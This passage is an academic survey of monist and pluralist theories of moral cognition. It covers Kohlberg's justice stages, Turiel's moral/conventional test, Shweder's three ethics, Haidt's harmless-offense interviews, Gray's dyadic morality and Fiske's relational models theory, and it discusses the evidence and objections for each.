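# Monist and Pluralist Theories of Moral Cognition

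## What it means to call moral cognition one thing or many

Moral cognition is the mental activity by which people judge an act or a person to be right or wrong. Monist psychologists hold that all moral judgment rests on one basic concern or process, while pluralists hold that it rests on several, none reducible to the others. Lawrence Kohlberg, an early and influential monist, thought the one basic concern was justice. Kurt Gray, the best-known monist today, thinks it is perceived harm, which is harm as the person judging sees it, whether or not the act actually hurts anyone. Gray's theory is called dyadic morality, and it has three pluralist rivals. Relational models theory starts from four basic patterns of relationship. Moral foundations theory posits a handful of evolved sensitivities to such things as cruelty, cheating and betrayal. Morality as cooperation derives moral rules from several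 recurrent problems of living together.

A story used in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) shows what monists and pluralists disagree about. A woman clearing out her closet finds an old national flag, no longer wants it, cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Interviewers told the story to richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. Of the 180 adults, 34 percent wanted the woman stopped or punished. The share ranged from none of the university students in Philadelphia to 63 percent of the poorer adults in Recife, in northeastern Brazil. Asked whether the act hurt anyone, 12 percent named a victim other than the woman, mostly "the country", and 8 percent thought she might harm herself, mostly through later guilt.

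Someone who condemns the woman might explain that the act does harm, or that it is disloyal. The two explanations are compatible in conversation, but as psychology they are rival claims about the judge's mind. On the harm account, the act seems wrong because the judge perceives some kind of victim, perhaps the nation or its veterans. On the loyalty account, the judge reacts to a betrayal of the group and needs no victim. If the judge became fully convinced that nobody could be hurt, the condemnation should fade on the harm account but persist on the loyalty account. The interview figures give some support to the loyalty account, since 34 percent wanted the woman stopped and at most 20 percent named any victim, so at least 14 percent condemned her without naming one. But people may sense a harm that they do not report to an interviewer, a possibility that Gray's side has emphasized.

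None of this bears directly on whether the woman did wrong. Philosophers have their own dispute between monism and pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) presents it as the question of whether happiness, liberty, friendship and other values all reduce to one "supervalue". A person can be a monist on that question and a pluralist on the psychological one, or the reverse, because human ethical abilities are limited and may not reflect how things really are, as *Moral Pluralism*, a set of lecture notes on those abilities, points out. A utilitarian who thinks that only well-being matters can accept that human minds also react to disloyalty, and treat the reaction as an error. W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties with nothing in common, could have kept his view even if he had learned that people detect only harm, by concluding that they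 fail to notice other things that matter morally.

The two disputes are still somewhat connected. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued for plural values on the grounds that a person who has chosen rightly can still reasonably regret the option given up, which would be odd if the options only offered more or less of the same thing. A monist about value can accept that people feel such regret, since this is a fact about minds, and explain it by saying that people's minds track several things at once.

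### Five things to count

Even within psychology, the question of whether moral cognition is one thing or many is incomplete, because researchers have counted at least five different things: the topics of moral rules, the mental processes that produce moral judgments, the evolved functions of morality, the dimensions on which people differ, and the brain systems involved.

Everyone agrees that people make moral judgments about many topics, so a long list of taboos is no argument against monism. Haidt and colleagues, for example, asked about a flag, a broken deathbed promise, a family that eats its dead dog, a brother and sister who kiss in secret, and a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before he cooks it. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Chelsea Schein and Gray reject separate moral foundations but accept a plurality of values.

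The current dispute is mostly about mental processes, the steps that lead from noticing an act to judging it. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) propose a single process. On their view, judging an act wrong means sorting it into a category, using the same general-purpose ability that people use to sort anything else. This form of monism gives harm no special place. The same process could sort acts by harm, loyalty and purity, so someone can hold that moral judgment uses one process while accepting that it involves many concerns.

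A trait's evolved function is the problem it helped our ancestors solve. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, suggest one very broad function for moral systems: to shift weight away from the individual's immediate interest and towards other people or the future. Most writers on the origins of morality prefer a longer list. *Questioning origins*, a paper on the evolutionary debate, describes a strong pluralist tendency, ranging from Michael Tomasello's sequence of steps, one of which matters most, to Kumar and Campbell's view that helpful behavior, emotions and cognitive abilities contributed equally. *Moral Pluralism* cites a finding by van Leeuwen and colleagues that people in regions with more infectious disease in the past put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, but not on harm or fairness. This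 fits the idea that purity rules once protected people from pathogens, but it does not single out purity, because loyalty and authority followed the same pattern.

Researchers use correlation to count the dimensions on which people differ. Two measures correlate when people who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. *Moral Monism and Pluralism* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, reports correlations of 0.88 between authority and loyalty and 0.80 between purity and authority on the questionnaire for moral foundations theory. The questionnaire's five scales therefore provide much less than five independent pieces of information about a person, and factor analysis, a technique for identifying the dimensions that answers share, might well find fewer than five. But measures can share a dimension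 without sharing a mechanism, just as arm length and leg length are correlated even though arms and legs are separate limbs.

Brain systems are the remaining candidate. Beal (2018), in *Raskolnikov's Confession*, a dissertation that draws its model of the moral mind from Dostoevsky, discusses brain scans that Joshua Greene and colleagues made of people considering whether to kill one person to save five. Regions linked to emotion and social thinking were more active when the dilemma was up close, such as when it involved pushing a man to his death, while regions linked to abstract problem-solving were more active when it was less personal, such as when it involved pulling a lever. Greene infers that two systems can compete to determine a moral judgment, and Beal takes this as one source of plurality in moral thought. A monist can accept these findings, because even seeing harm requires working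 out both who intended what and who is suffering, and those two tasks need not use the same brain region.

Whether moral cognition is one thing or many can depend on the level at which it is described, as an invented case shows. Ana condemns a theft, a son's broken promise to visit his mother's grave, and the use of the flag as a rag. These are three topics, but if she reacts each time because she pictures a victim (the shopkeeper, the mother's spirit, the country), a single process produces all three judgments. Some of the adults whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed did name the spirit and the country as victims. Ana's neighbor judges in the same way but does not believe that spirits or countries can suffer, so he objects only to the theft. If people in their town differ in how harshly they judge any injury and, independently, in what they think can be injured, a statistician who surveyed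 them would find two dimensions even though everyone judges by one process. A pluralist describing the survey results and a monist describing the process could both be right.

### What a successful reduction would have to show

A monist cannot establish by definition that all other moral concerns reduce to perceived harm, or to any other single concern. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues distinguish two claims. One is that immoral acts are *by definition* those that result from perceived harm, which no experiment could test. The other is that whenever a person judges an act immoral, that person also perceives harm, which could turn out to be false. Researchers can test the second claim without first agreeing on what morality is, because participants use their own sense of "wrong". The test might show that the claim holds for some people but not for others.

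If moral judgment reduces to perceived harm, how harmful people find an act should at least predict how wrong they find it, in odd cases as well as ordinary ones. In the 1993 interviews, however, among people who took a moralizing stance towards the stories, their emotional reaction to the act predicted their verdict better than their belief about whether it hurt anyone.

Causation is harder to show. Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality predicts influence in both directions, so that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, and seeing an act as wrong leads people to find harm in it. If the second effect is real, perceived harm and wrongness will correlate even in people who first judged an act wrong only because it was disloyal, so even a strong correlation is little evidence that perceived harm caused the judgment. Monists need an experiment that changes how much harm people perceive,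 keeps the rest of the act the same, and finds that judgments of wrongness change with perceived harm.

The strictest demand of harm-based monism is that once researchers know how much harm a person sees in an act, learning how disloyal or impure that person finds it should not improve their prediction of the verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe two studies of attitudes to same-sex marriage whose results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured harm differently. Schein, Gray and others asked how harmful people found same-sex marriage itself. Disgust predicted moral condemnation, but perceived harm accounted for the entire link. Koleva and colleagues measured how much people care about harm in general, and found that concern with purity predicted people's position where the other foundations did not. Their result leaves open whether purity would still predict anything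 after controlling for perceived harm in the particular case. Schein's result is also inconclusive, because people who already condemned same-sex marriage could have rated it as more harmful for that reason.

Another question is whether "harm" names one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a theory on which well-being is the only value may be monist in name only, if "well-being" is shorthand for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. According to Zhang and colleagues, Haidt and colleagues have made a similar objection to Gray. Gray's side recognizes physical harm, emotional harm, harm to groups, harm through disrespect and spiritual harm, which to Haidt look like the old plural concerns under a new label. Haidt adds that if every condemned act counts as harmful to somebody, no observation could count against the theory. This objection would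 defeat the theory if researchers inferred harm from condemnation, but it is much weaker if they measure harm separately, with a question people can answer no to.

### Beal's objection

In *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* (2019), Bree Beal describes the debate between monists and pluralists as a dispute over the number of moral values, and denies that values, whether one or many, can explain the breadth of the moral domain. In the dissertation, Beal argues that such explanations are circular. Suppose a psychologist lists harm, loyalty and purity as the moral values. The psychologist must then explain why these are moral when punctuality and thrift are not. Answering that they are the values people use in moral judgment assumes the distinction that the list was meant to explain, and cutting the list to one value doesn't solve the problem.

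Beal would count "ontological frames" instead. A frame is a person's understanding of what something is, and it brings with it a sense of how the thing ought to be. In the dissertation's example, a chair hanging upside down from a museum ceiling is useless as a seat but may be excellent as a work of art. For Beal, people first take certain things to be valuable in themselves and not merely useful, and moral obligations then concern how to act towards those things. Someone who sees a flag as a symbol, a means of public expression, will think it doesn't matter what happens to it in a private bathroom, while someone who sees the cloth itself as sacred will think moral law applies there too. These two people might care equally about loyalty, but they disagree about what the flag is.

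One person can also hold several frames at once. In Beal's example, a commanding officer sees each member of the unit both as a soldier with a job to do and as a human being whose life counts apart from any calculation. Beal concludes that inner conflict would occur even if there were only one moral value. In *Cognition in moral space*, Beal and Gogia (2021) develop this idea into formal hypotheses that judgments follow directly from where people place an object on a few morally relevant dimensions, and that abstract values are side effects.

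The objection counts against anyone who offers a list of values as an account of what morality is. It has less force against the testable claim that Giner-Sorolla and colleagues describe, which relies on participants' own use of "wrong" and can do without a definition. It also doesn't end the counting, because "a few" dimensions is still a number. A monist could also reply that seeing a flag as sacred just is seeing it as something that can be injured, so frames contribute to perceived harm and do not replace it. Beal acknowledges that the dissertation's definition can accommodate any personal philosophy and any passing intuition. The definition is therefore open to the complaint Haidt made about harm, unless researchers can identify a person's frame before they know the verdict.

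The number of basic moral concerns matters to anyone who wants to write down human values, for example as a target for an AI system. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who favors using preference utilitarianism for this purpose, and so a single master value. If people in fact judge by several irreducible concerns, a faithful description of their judgments has to include each concern and how people weigh them against one another. But the number of concerns does not determine the length of the description, because even a single concern such as harm might take volumes to define.

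## From one principle of justice to three ethics (1958–1997)

Lawrence Kohlberg's theory grew out of his 1958 doctoral dissertation, for which he asked boys aged 10 to 16 in the Chicago area to solve moral dilemmas and explain their answers. In the most famous dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her but charges ten times what it costs to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price. The druggist will neither lower the price nor wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

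Kohlberg sorted people by the reasons they gave, not by whether they approved of the theft. He described six stages of reasoning, two at each of three levels. At the preconventional level, a child thinks about the consequences for Heinz, such as going to prison (stage 1) or losing the wife he needs (stage 2). At the conventional level, people appeal to what others expect of a good husband (stage 3) or argue that society would fall apart if everyone broke the law (stage 4). Postconventional thinkers ask whether the law itself is justified. At stage 5 they judge it by how well it protects people's rights and welfare, and at stage 6 by principles of justice that a person could accept without knowing whether they would be Heinz, his wife or the druggist. Kohlberg's group eventually dropped stage 6 from its scoring manual because it found so few examples.

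Haidt (1992), in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, the dissertation behind the flag interviews, stresses that on this theory children work out morality for themselves rather than receiving it from adults. They do so by taking other people's roles in disputes, and they move on when their current way of thinking cannot settle a conflict. Loyalty to one's family cannot settle competing claims between two families. A law can, but it cannot settle a disagreement about whether the law itself is fair. Someone who keeps moving on in this way ends up with justice. Kohlberg took from Socrates the slogan that "virtue is ultimately one, not many", and he identified that one virtue as justice.

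Yet Kohlberg also held that almost everyone, everywhere, uses the same thirty basic moral concepts. His monism was about the end point of development, which many people never reach. People at the conventional level value tradition and their group's expectations for their own sake, whatever the consequences. A psychologist counting ordinary people's concerns would have to include these. To set them aside, Kohlberg needed to show that postconventional thinking is more advanced than conventional thinking, not just different.

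His cross-cultural results did not settle that. In 1971 he reported that stage 5 was the most common stage among middle-class Americans by age 16, while 16-year-olds in villages in Turkey and Yucatán showed almost no postconventional thinking. Middle-class teenagers in Mexico and Taiwan fell in between, as did poorer American teenagers. (Under the stricter scoring his group later adopted, hardly any American teenagers reached stage 5 either.) Kohlberg attributed the differences to authoritarian upbringing and a lack of practice in making rules with others. But the results would look the same if stage 5 simply described Western middle-class morality. John Snarey, who reviewed 44 studies from 27 cultures in 1985, thought the dilemmas worked well abroad with small adaptations, but that the criteria for postconventional thinking missed other kinds of advanced thought, such as the Hindu emphasis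 on the value of all life.

### Gilligan and care

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, objected that he had built his theory on interviews with boys. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she contrasted two eleven-year-olds. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy looked for another way, such as a loan, and worried that the wife might get sicker with Heinz in prison. Kohlberg's system gave Jake the higher score. Gilligan thought Amy was doing a different kind of moral thinking, concerned with care and keeping relationships intact, and that this kind was more common among women.

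Later research contradicted Gilligan on sex differences. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found that men and women mostly reached the same stages, and that where men scored higher, they also tended to have more education or better jobs. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the studies that had measured care and justice reasoning directly. Women used care reasoning more, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used justice reasoning more, by 0.19, so the two sexes overlapped heavily on both.

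None of this shows that care is a form of justice. If men and women had both concerns equally, Gilligan would be wrong about women but still right that Kohlberg had left something out. In 1983 Kohlberg conceded that attention to care enlarged the moral domain, though he kept justice at its center.

### Turiel's test

Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted that young children think of all rules alike. Kohlberg's interviews partly measured the ability to talk like a moral philosopher, so Turiel asked simpler questions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A child hears that a girl has pushed a boy off a swing, and is asked whether that was wrong, whether it would be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at a school in another country. If the child says yes each time, Turiel counts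 the judgment as moral. If the child thinks a change of rule or place would make the act all right, as most do about wearing pajamas to school, he counts it as conventional. Most children draw the distinction by age four, which clearly contradicts Kohlberg's view that they begin by equating wrongness with punishment.

These questions don't mention harm, but Turiel linked the moral answers to harm through a theory of how children learn. A child who sees someone hit sees the victim's pain, remembers being in pain, compares what happened with what would have happened without the blow, and concludes that people shouldn't hit each other. Hitting would still hurt if the principal allowed it, so the child would still judge it wrong. Wearing pajamas to school, by contrast, is wrong only because the school expects other clothes.

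Turiel first described morality in terms of justice, then added rights and welfare, and his school has since added fairness and equality. It is therefore unclear whether he was a monist. Zhang and colleagues list him with Gilligan among the early pluralists because he added harm avoidance to Kohlberg's principle of justice. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter that defends a newer harm theory, credits him with the view that harm fully determines how people tell right from wrong.

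Turiel's claim would be false if people gave the moral pattern of answers about an act they thought harmed no one, treated no one unjustly and violated no one's rights. The early studies were unlikely to find such an act because they used moral examples like hitting and stealing and conventional ones like chewing gum in class. Turiel also assumed that the test detects moral judgment. He borrowed its criteria from philosophers, who never agreed on whether moral judgments must have these features despite arguing about it for decades.

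### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and moral development*, asked about a much wider range of acts. They interviewed 180 children aged 5 to 13 and 60 adults in Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago, and the same numbers of Brahmans in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India. They also interviewed 120 people from "Untouchable" families there. Everyone judged 39 short cases. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as a man kicking a sleeping dog or someone cutting in line for a movie. Others came from fieldwork on local rules about food, dress and mourning. In one, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. In another, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death.

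Both Indians and Americans condemned the man who kicked the dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with the haircut or the fish. The Indians considered both to be serious wrongs, and their answers about whether the rules could differ or change made these moral matters by Turiel's criteria. They judged many such breaches to be worse than acts Turiel would have called moral violations. Children and adults of high and low caste agreed on this, and the researchers concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a mere convention.

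Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same volume, Kagan and Lamb's *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They argued mainly that Indians and Americans disagreed about facts. Shweder himself had reported that people in Bhubaneswar believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire, so a widow who ate it might have sex and cause her husband's spirit great suffering. An American who believed these things might condemn the son and the widow too. On this reading, Indians and Americans both base morality on harm but disagree about what causes it. Turiel, Killen and Helwig also pointed out that Shweder's team had found little conventional thinking even among Americans, where Turiel's group had found plenty. If the questions were bad at detecting convention, the failure to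 find it in Bhubaneswar was weaker evidence that it was absent there.

We cannot tell from the interviews which reading is right, because they did not establish whether people saw a victim in each act they judged. It would have helped to interview Brahmans who doubted that a haircut endangers the soul. If they condemned the son anyway, the condemnation would not depend on the belief about harm. Turiel and his colleagues showed that a harm could explain some of the judgments, but not that it produced them.

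The beliefs are also odd examples of purely factual disagreement, because the harm seems to depend on a duty. A man can believe that a mushroom is poisonous without having any view about whether eating it is a duty or a sin. It is harder to see why the father's soul would be hurt unless the son had failed to mourn properly, or why the husband's spirit would suffer unless his widow still owed him fidelity. A harm theorist can accept this and say that people who have absorbed the belief, wherever it came from, condemn the act because they picture the suffering. *The Moral Domain* takes this position, treating perceptions of harm as intuitive and as varying between cultures.

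### Autonomy, community and divinity

Shweder's group next studied the reasons Indians gave for their judgments. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group identified 25 basic elements in the interviews, such as male superiority, and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the most closely associated elements into groups and then joins those groups into larger ones. The analysis produced three broad "ethics". Shweder had sketched them in 1990, and he, Nancy Much, Manamohan Mahapatra and Lawrence Park gave the full account in 1997.

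Jensen and McKenzie explain that each ethic has its own view of what a person is. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with interests and preferences, and moral reasons concern harm, rights and fairness. In the ethic of community, a person is a member of a group with a role to fill, and reasons concern duty, respect and the good of the group. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a spiritual being, and reasons concern sin, purity and the natural or divine order. Someone could object to the son's haircut on all three grounds, because it hurts his father, neglects his duty as the eldest son, and pollutes him. Kohlberg's justice and Turiel's harm and rights all belong to autonomy, so in Shweder's view the two men had been arguing within one of the three ethics. The food and sex rules of Leviticus draw heavily on the ethic of divinity, though it may seem exotic to secular Westerners.

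The analysis doesn't establish that there are exactly three ethics. Hierarchical clustering starts with every element on its own and can continue until all of them are in one group, so an analyst has to decide where to stop. The elements also came from people's explanations, and people can give several kinds of reason for a judgment that a single process produced. Dungan and Young, in *Moral Psychology*, describe a 1999 experiment that provides some independent support for the three. Students in Japan and the United States chose a face or an emotion word to match various violations. They tended to match violations of autonomy with anger, those of community with contempt and those of divinity with disgust. Dungan and Young still worry that a theory that divides morality by content offers no principled way to choose between three, five or eleven domains.

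### Condemning acts that hurt nobody

Haidt and colleagues designed their 1993 study to meet Turiel's objections to the Bhubaneswar interviews. They chose offensive acts that they expected people in both the United States and Brazil to consider harmless, including the bathroom flag, the eaten dog and the supermarket chicken, and they asked about harm directly. They interviewed 360 people, 30 in each of 12 groups made up of richer and poorer adults and children in Philadelphia, Recife and Porto Alegre, a city in Brazil's wealthy south. The richer adults were university students. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, and whether the person who did it should be stopped or punished. The interviewer also asked whether it would be fine for the act to be customary in one country and not in another. People who thought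 one country's custom was bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere.

The table gives the adults' average percentages across the five stories.

| Adults | Someone is hurt | It would bother me | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
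| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

The effect of social class was surprising. Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their poorer neighbors, and among adults, most of the differences between cities were too small to be statistically reliable. Class and race coincided in Philadelphia, where all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones white, but the class difference also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white.

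Turiel's factual-belief reply does not fit these results well. The groups differed little in how often they saw a victim but enormously in how often they condemned the act. Haidt and colleagues also looked only at cases in which participants said both that nobody was hurt and that the act would bother them. In those cases, poorer adults in Philadelphia still wanted to stop or punish the person who did it 78 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the students. Participants may have sensed harm without saying so. To explain the gap, though, this would have to be much more common among the poorer adults than among the students, even though the two groups reported about the same amount of harm when asked.

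Edward Royzman and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2014. To judge whether an act would be wrong under other customs, people have to imagine a different world, and perhaps poorer participants were worse at this or less inclined to try. In support, Royzman's team found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a society that had agreed to allow it. But the team did not compare social classes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The 1993 data also count against this explanation, because the poorer Philadelphia adults could evidently imagine different customs when the custom was a dress code. Only 10 percent of them said it was wrong everywhere to ignore a school's uniform rule, while 87 percent said this of sex with a chicken.

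A stronger objection is that Haidt and colleagues did not use Turiel's full test. They never asked whether the act would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. Turiel's school also does not accept a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgment, since people punish breaches of convention too. In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used similar stories with questions much closer to Turiel's. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

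Turiel had already reported a similar result in 1991, with Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb. Many American students in their research considered incest wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, but justified this by appealing to what is normal, natural or customary, and usually not to harm, rights or justice. The researchers reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases. That protects the link between morality and harm by making it partly a matter of definition.

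The 1993 comparison between harm and emotion is weaker evidence against Turiel than it looks. In the seven groups that mostly moralized, people's answers about whether an act would bother them matched their answers about whether it was universally wrong in 70 percent of cases, while their answers about harm matched in 56 percent. But these groups called the acts universally wrong about 76 percent of the time, so always predicting condemnation would have been more accurate than using either answer. They also said they would be bothered roughly 67 percent of the time but named a victim only 40 percent of the time. At these rates, chance alone would produce agreement of about 59 percent for bother and 45 percent for harm, and each did about 11 points better than that. In the four permissive groups, harm matched more often than bother, by 66 percent to 55, but adjusting for chance roughly removes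 that difference too.

Haidt and colleagues concluded that emotion can lead people directly to condemn an act, and that they can then look for a harm to justify the condemnation. Some participants had strong convictions but struggled to defend them, which Haidt later called moral dumbfounding. One child, asked why the woman shouldn't clean with the flag, said hesitantly that it might clog the drain.

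The study was also an early test of Shweder's three ethics outside India. Haidt and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave, counting any mention of harm under autonomy. The Philadelphia students appealed to autonomy in 59 percent of their answers, while poorer adults in all three cities appealed more often to community. Many of the poorer participants just restated the rule, saying, for example, that you're not supposed to cut up the flag. Only 12 percent of adults' reasons and 5 percent of children's appealed to divinity, even though most of the stories were meant to disgust. Divinity was the most common kind of reason only for the chicken story.

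## Relational models theory (from 1991)

Shweder's group sorted the reasons people gave for their judgments. Alan Fiske, an anthropologist who had done fieldwork among the Moose people of Burkina Faso, started instead from the ways people organize their dealings with each other. In his relational models theory, published in 1991, he proposed that people everywhere use four basic patterns, singly or in combination, to coordinate nearly all of social life. *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (Rai and Fiske, 2011) turned this into a theory of morality, in which an act is wrong when it violates the pattern people are using for the relationship.

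Suppose a group of people have a large pot of stew. Under communal sharing, everyone eats what they need and nobody keeps track. Under authority ranking, the elders eat first and take the best meat, but they must also make sure the young get enough. Under equality matching, everyone gets the same number of ladles, or people take turns cooking for each other. Under market pricing, people pay by the bowl, or receive stew in proportion to the ingredients they brought. Fiske contrasts these four models with two cases in which people do not coordinate. In an asocial interaction, someone takes the stew by force. In a null interaction, people don't take each other into account, like neighbors in a large building who never notice each other.

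Most real relationships combine several models, and one model can be nested in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* gives the example of ordering food from a waiter. The customer is buying a service, which is market pricing, but the service consists of taking the customer's orders, which is authority ranking. Similarly, citizens who elect a leader use equality matching (one person, one vote) to set up a hierarchy. Because people can keep nesting models this way, the four models allow an unlimited number of social arrangements.

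### Scales and exchanges

Fiske noticed that his models resemble the four scales of measurement the psychologist S. S. Stevens had described in 1946. A nominal scale only sorts things into categories. An ordinal scale ranks them. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal units, so differences can be compared. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice another. In Fiske's account, communal sharing requires people to know only who is in the group, authority ranking who is above whom, equality matching how far out of balance two people are, and market pricing the ratio between what each gives and gets.

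Suppose an elder gets six ladles of stew and a youth gets two. Under communal sharing, any other split would be just as acceptable, as long as both belong to the group. Under authority ranking, five and three would also be acceptable, because the elder still gets more. Under equality matching, giving each one more ladle would make no difference, because the gap between them would still be four ladles. Under market pricing, the extra ladles would matter, because they change the ratio from 3:1 to 7:3.

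Each scale allows certain changes to the numbers without loss of meaning. A nominal scale allows any relabeling that keeps different categories distinct, and an ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, and a ratio scale only *x* → *ax*. Each scale allows only some of the changes allowed by the one before, so the models run from the most symmetrical and least informative (communal sharing) to the least symmetrical and most informative (market pricing). Rai and Fiske infer that children should become sensitive to the four models in that order. Jean Piaget's finding that children's sense of equality develops after their respect for authority fits part of the sequence, but the rest still needs testing.

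The close match between the list of models and Stevens's list of scales does not show that people sharing food represent each other on such scales. It also cannot explain why there should be exactly four models, because measurement theorists have since described other scales.

Favre and Sornette (2013), in *A generic model of dyadic social relationships*, tried to explain the number of models by working out what two parties can do to each other. Each can do one thing (X), another thing (Y) or nothing, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible interactions. A relationship can include any combination of the eight interactions in which something happens, which makes 2⁸ = 256 relationships, counting the one in which nothing ever happens. They then asked whether the parties do the same thing, whether either does nothing, and, if they act differently, whether they can swap roles. The answers produce six categories,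 which the table illustrates with food.

| What the two parties do | Example | Fiske's category |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, in exchange | Two families take turns hosting dinner | Equality matching |
| Different things, and they can swap roles | One sells the other grain, and may buy grain next time | Market pricing |
| Different things, and they cannot swap roles | A chief hands out grain and a follower obeys | Authority ranking |
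| One gives with no linked return, and either can be the giver | Friends feed each other when hungry | Communal sharing |
| Only one ever acts | A thief keeps taking a farmer's grain | Asocial |
| Neither acts | Two people never meet | Null |

Allowing more than two kinds of action produces the same six categories, so Favre and Sornette conclude that Fiske's four models cover every coordinated relationship between two parties. They prove that every relationship fits into one of the six categories, which is unsurprising because the yes-or-no questions leave no gaps. But the categories match Fiske's models only loosely. A mother who feeds her baby gets no food back, which puts her in the same category as the thief. Favre and Sornette accept that this category also includes kind acts, and suggest that "unilateral" might be a better name for it. Someone who buys bread every morning and never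 sells the baker anything has the same pattern of exchanges with the baker as the follower has with the chief. The derivation also ignores amounts, so it leaves out proportion, which Fiske considers the essence of market pricing.

### Four moral motives

Rai and Fiske pair each model with a moral motive. Unity goes with communal sharing and leads people to help group members according to need, to share responsibility for what any member does, and to keep the group free of contamination. Among the Ache foragers of Paraguay, for example, hunters often receive only a small part of their own kill, and families who cannot hunt still eat. Hierarchy goes with authority ranking and obliges subordinates to obey and superiors to guide and protect them. Equality goes with equality matching and calls for returning favors, taking turns and retaliating in kind. Proportionality goes with market pricing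 and requires that rewards match contributions and that benefits justify costs. Rai and Fiske place utilitarianism under proportionality because it weighs everyone's gains and losses on one scale.

In its strongest form, their claim is that no act is right or wrong independently of the relationship in which it occurs. They cite a 1985 experiment by Margaret Clark and Barbara Waddell in which a partner did not offer to repay a favor. People felt more exploited by this if the experimenters had led them to expect an exchange relationship, but not if they expected a communal one. Similarly, supporters of affirmative action often appeal to equality between ethnic groups, while opponents appeal to proportionality, saying that places should go to the best-qualified applicants. On this theory, "fairness" covers at least these two concerns, and a later questionnaire for moral foundations theory also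 separated equality from proportionality.

Rai and Fiske also group loyalty and purity, which others keep apart, under Unity, because impure acts pollute the group. They point out that societies differ on which relatives count as forbidden partners, so what people call incest depends on how they define kinship. They predict that people who identify strongly with their nation will judge someone who cleans a toilet with its flag most harshly. That seems likely, but a theory that treats loyalty as a separate concern would predict it too.

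Rai and Fiske claim that people often commit violence because they think it is right. In 2006 a man kidnapped and raped Zahra al-Azzo, a young woman from Damascus. After she came home, her older brother stabbed her to death in her sleep, and that night the family held a celebration. Rai and Fiske argue that the family acted from Unity, believing that the rape had defiled all of them and that only her death could restore their place in the community. Other motives can also lead to violence: Hierarchy when an officer flogs a disobedient sailor, Equality when two clans kill each other's members in a feud, and Proportionality when a government bombs a city to save more lives elsewhere. Rai and Fiske do not excuse any of this violence. They also accept that people do wrong out of temptation or self-interest, and that citing a moral motive afterwards doesn't make such acts moral.

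Some evidence supports the theory. In a 2007 experiment by Daniel Kelly and colleagues, participants accepted the beating of insubordinate sailors in the 17th century, when it was normal practice. A comparison of small-scale societies found more support for violence against outsiders than against insiders, and the gap depended on how loyal people felt to their own community. A desire for retribution predicts support for torture better than its perceived benefits do, although supporters often cite those benefits to defend it.

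However, the four motives are easy to find after the fact. William Calley, the American lieutenant convicted over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, said he had followed orders. Rai and Fiske suggest that he may have acted from Hierarchy, but may also have seen the villagers as a contaminant (Unity), wanted to avenge dead Americans (Equality), or thought the killings would weaken the enemy's morale (Proportionality). If all four motives can explain the same massacre, researchers need a way to establish which one was at work before they ask people for their verdict, as with perceived harm and Beal's frames.

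### What culture supplies

The models have no content of their own. People cannot apply "defer to your betters" until someone decides whether "better" means older or more capable. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) explain that cultures supply this content through implementation rules, which people mostly learn without stating them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds of rule that Fiske distinguished. The first determines which activities a model governs. For instance, some cultures organize marriage by authority ranking, while others find that immoral. The second determines who belongs to the group or who holds which rank. The third defines what counts as an equal share, a turn or a sign of respect. The fourth concerns how people display the relationship, such as through the height of a throne or the size of an office. The fifth is a culture's general preference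 for some models over others.

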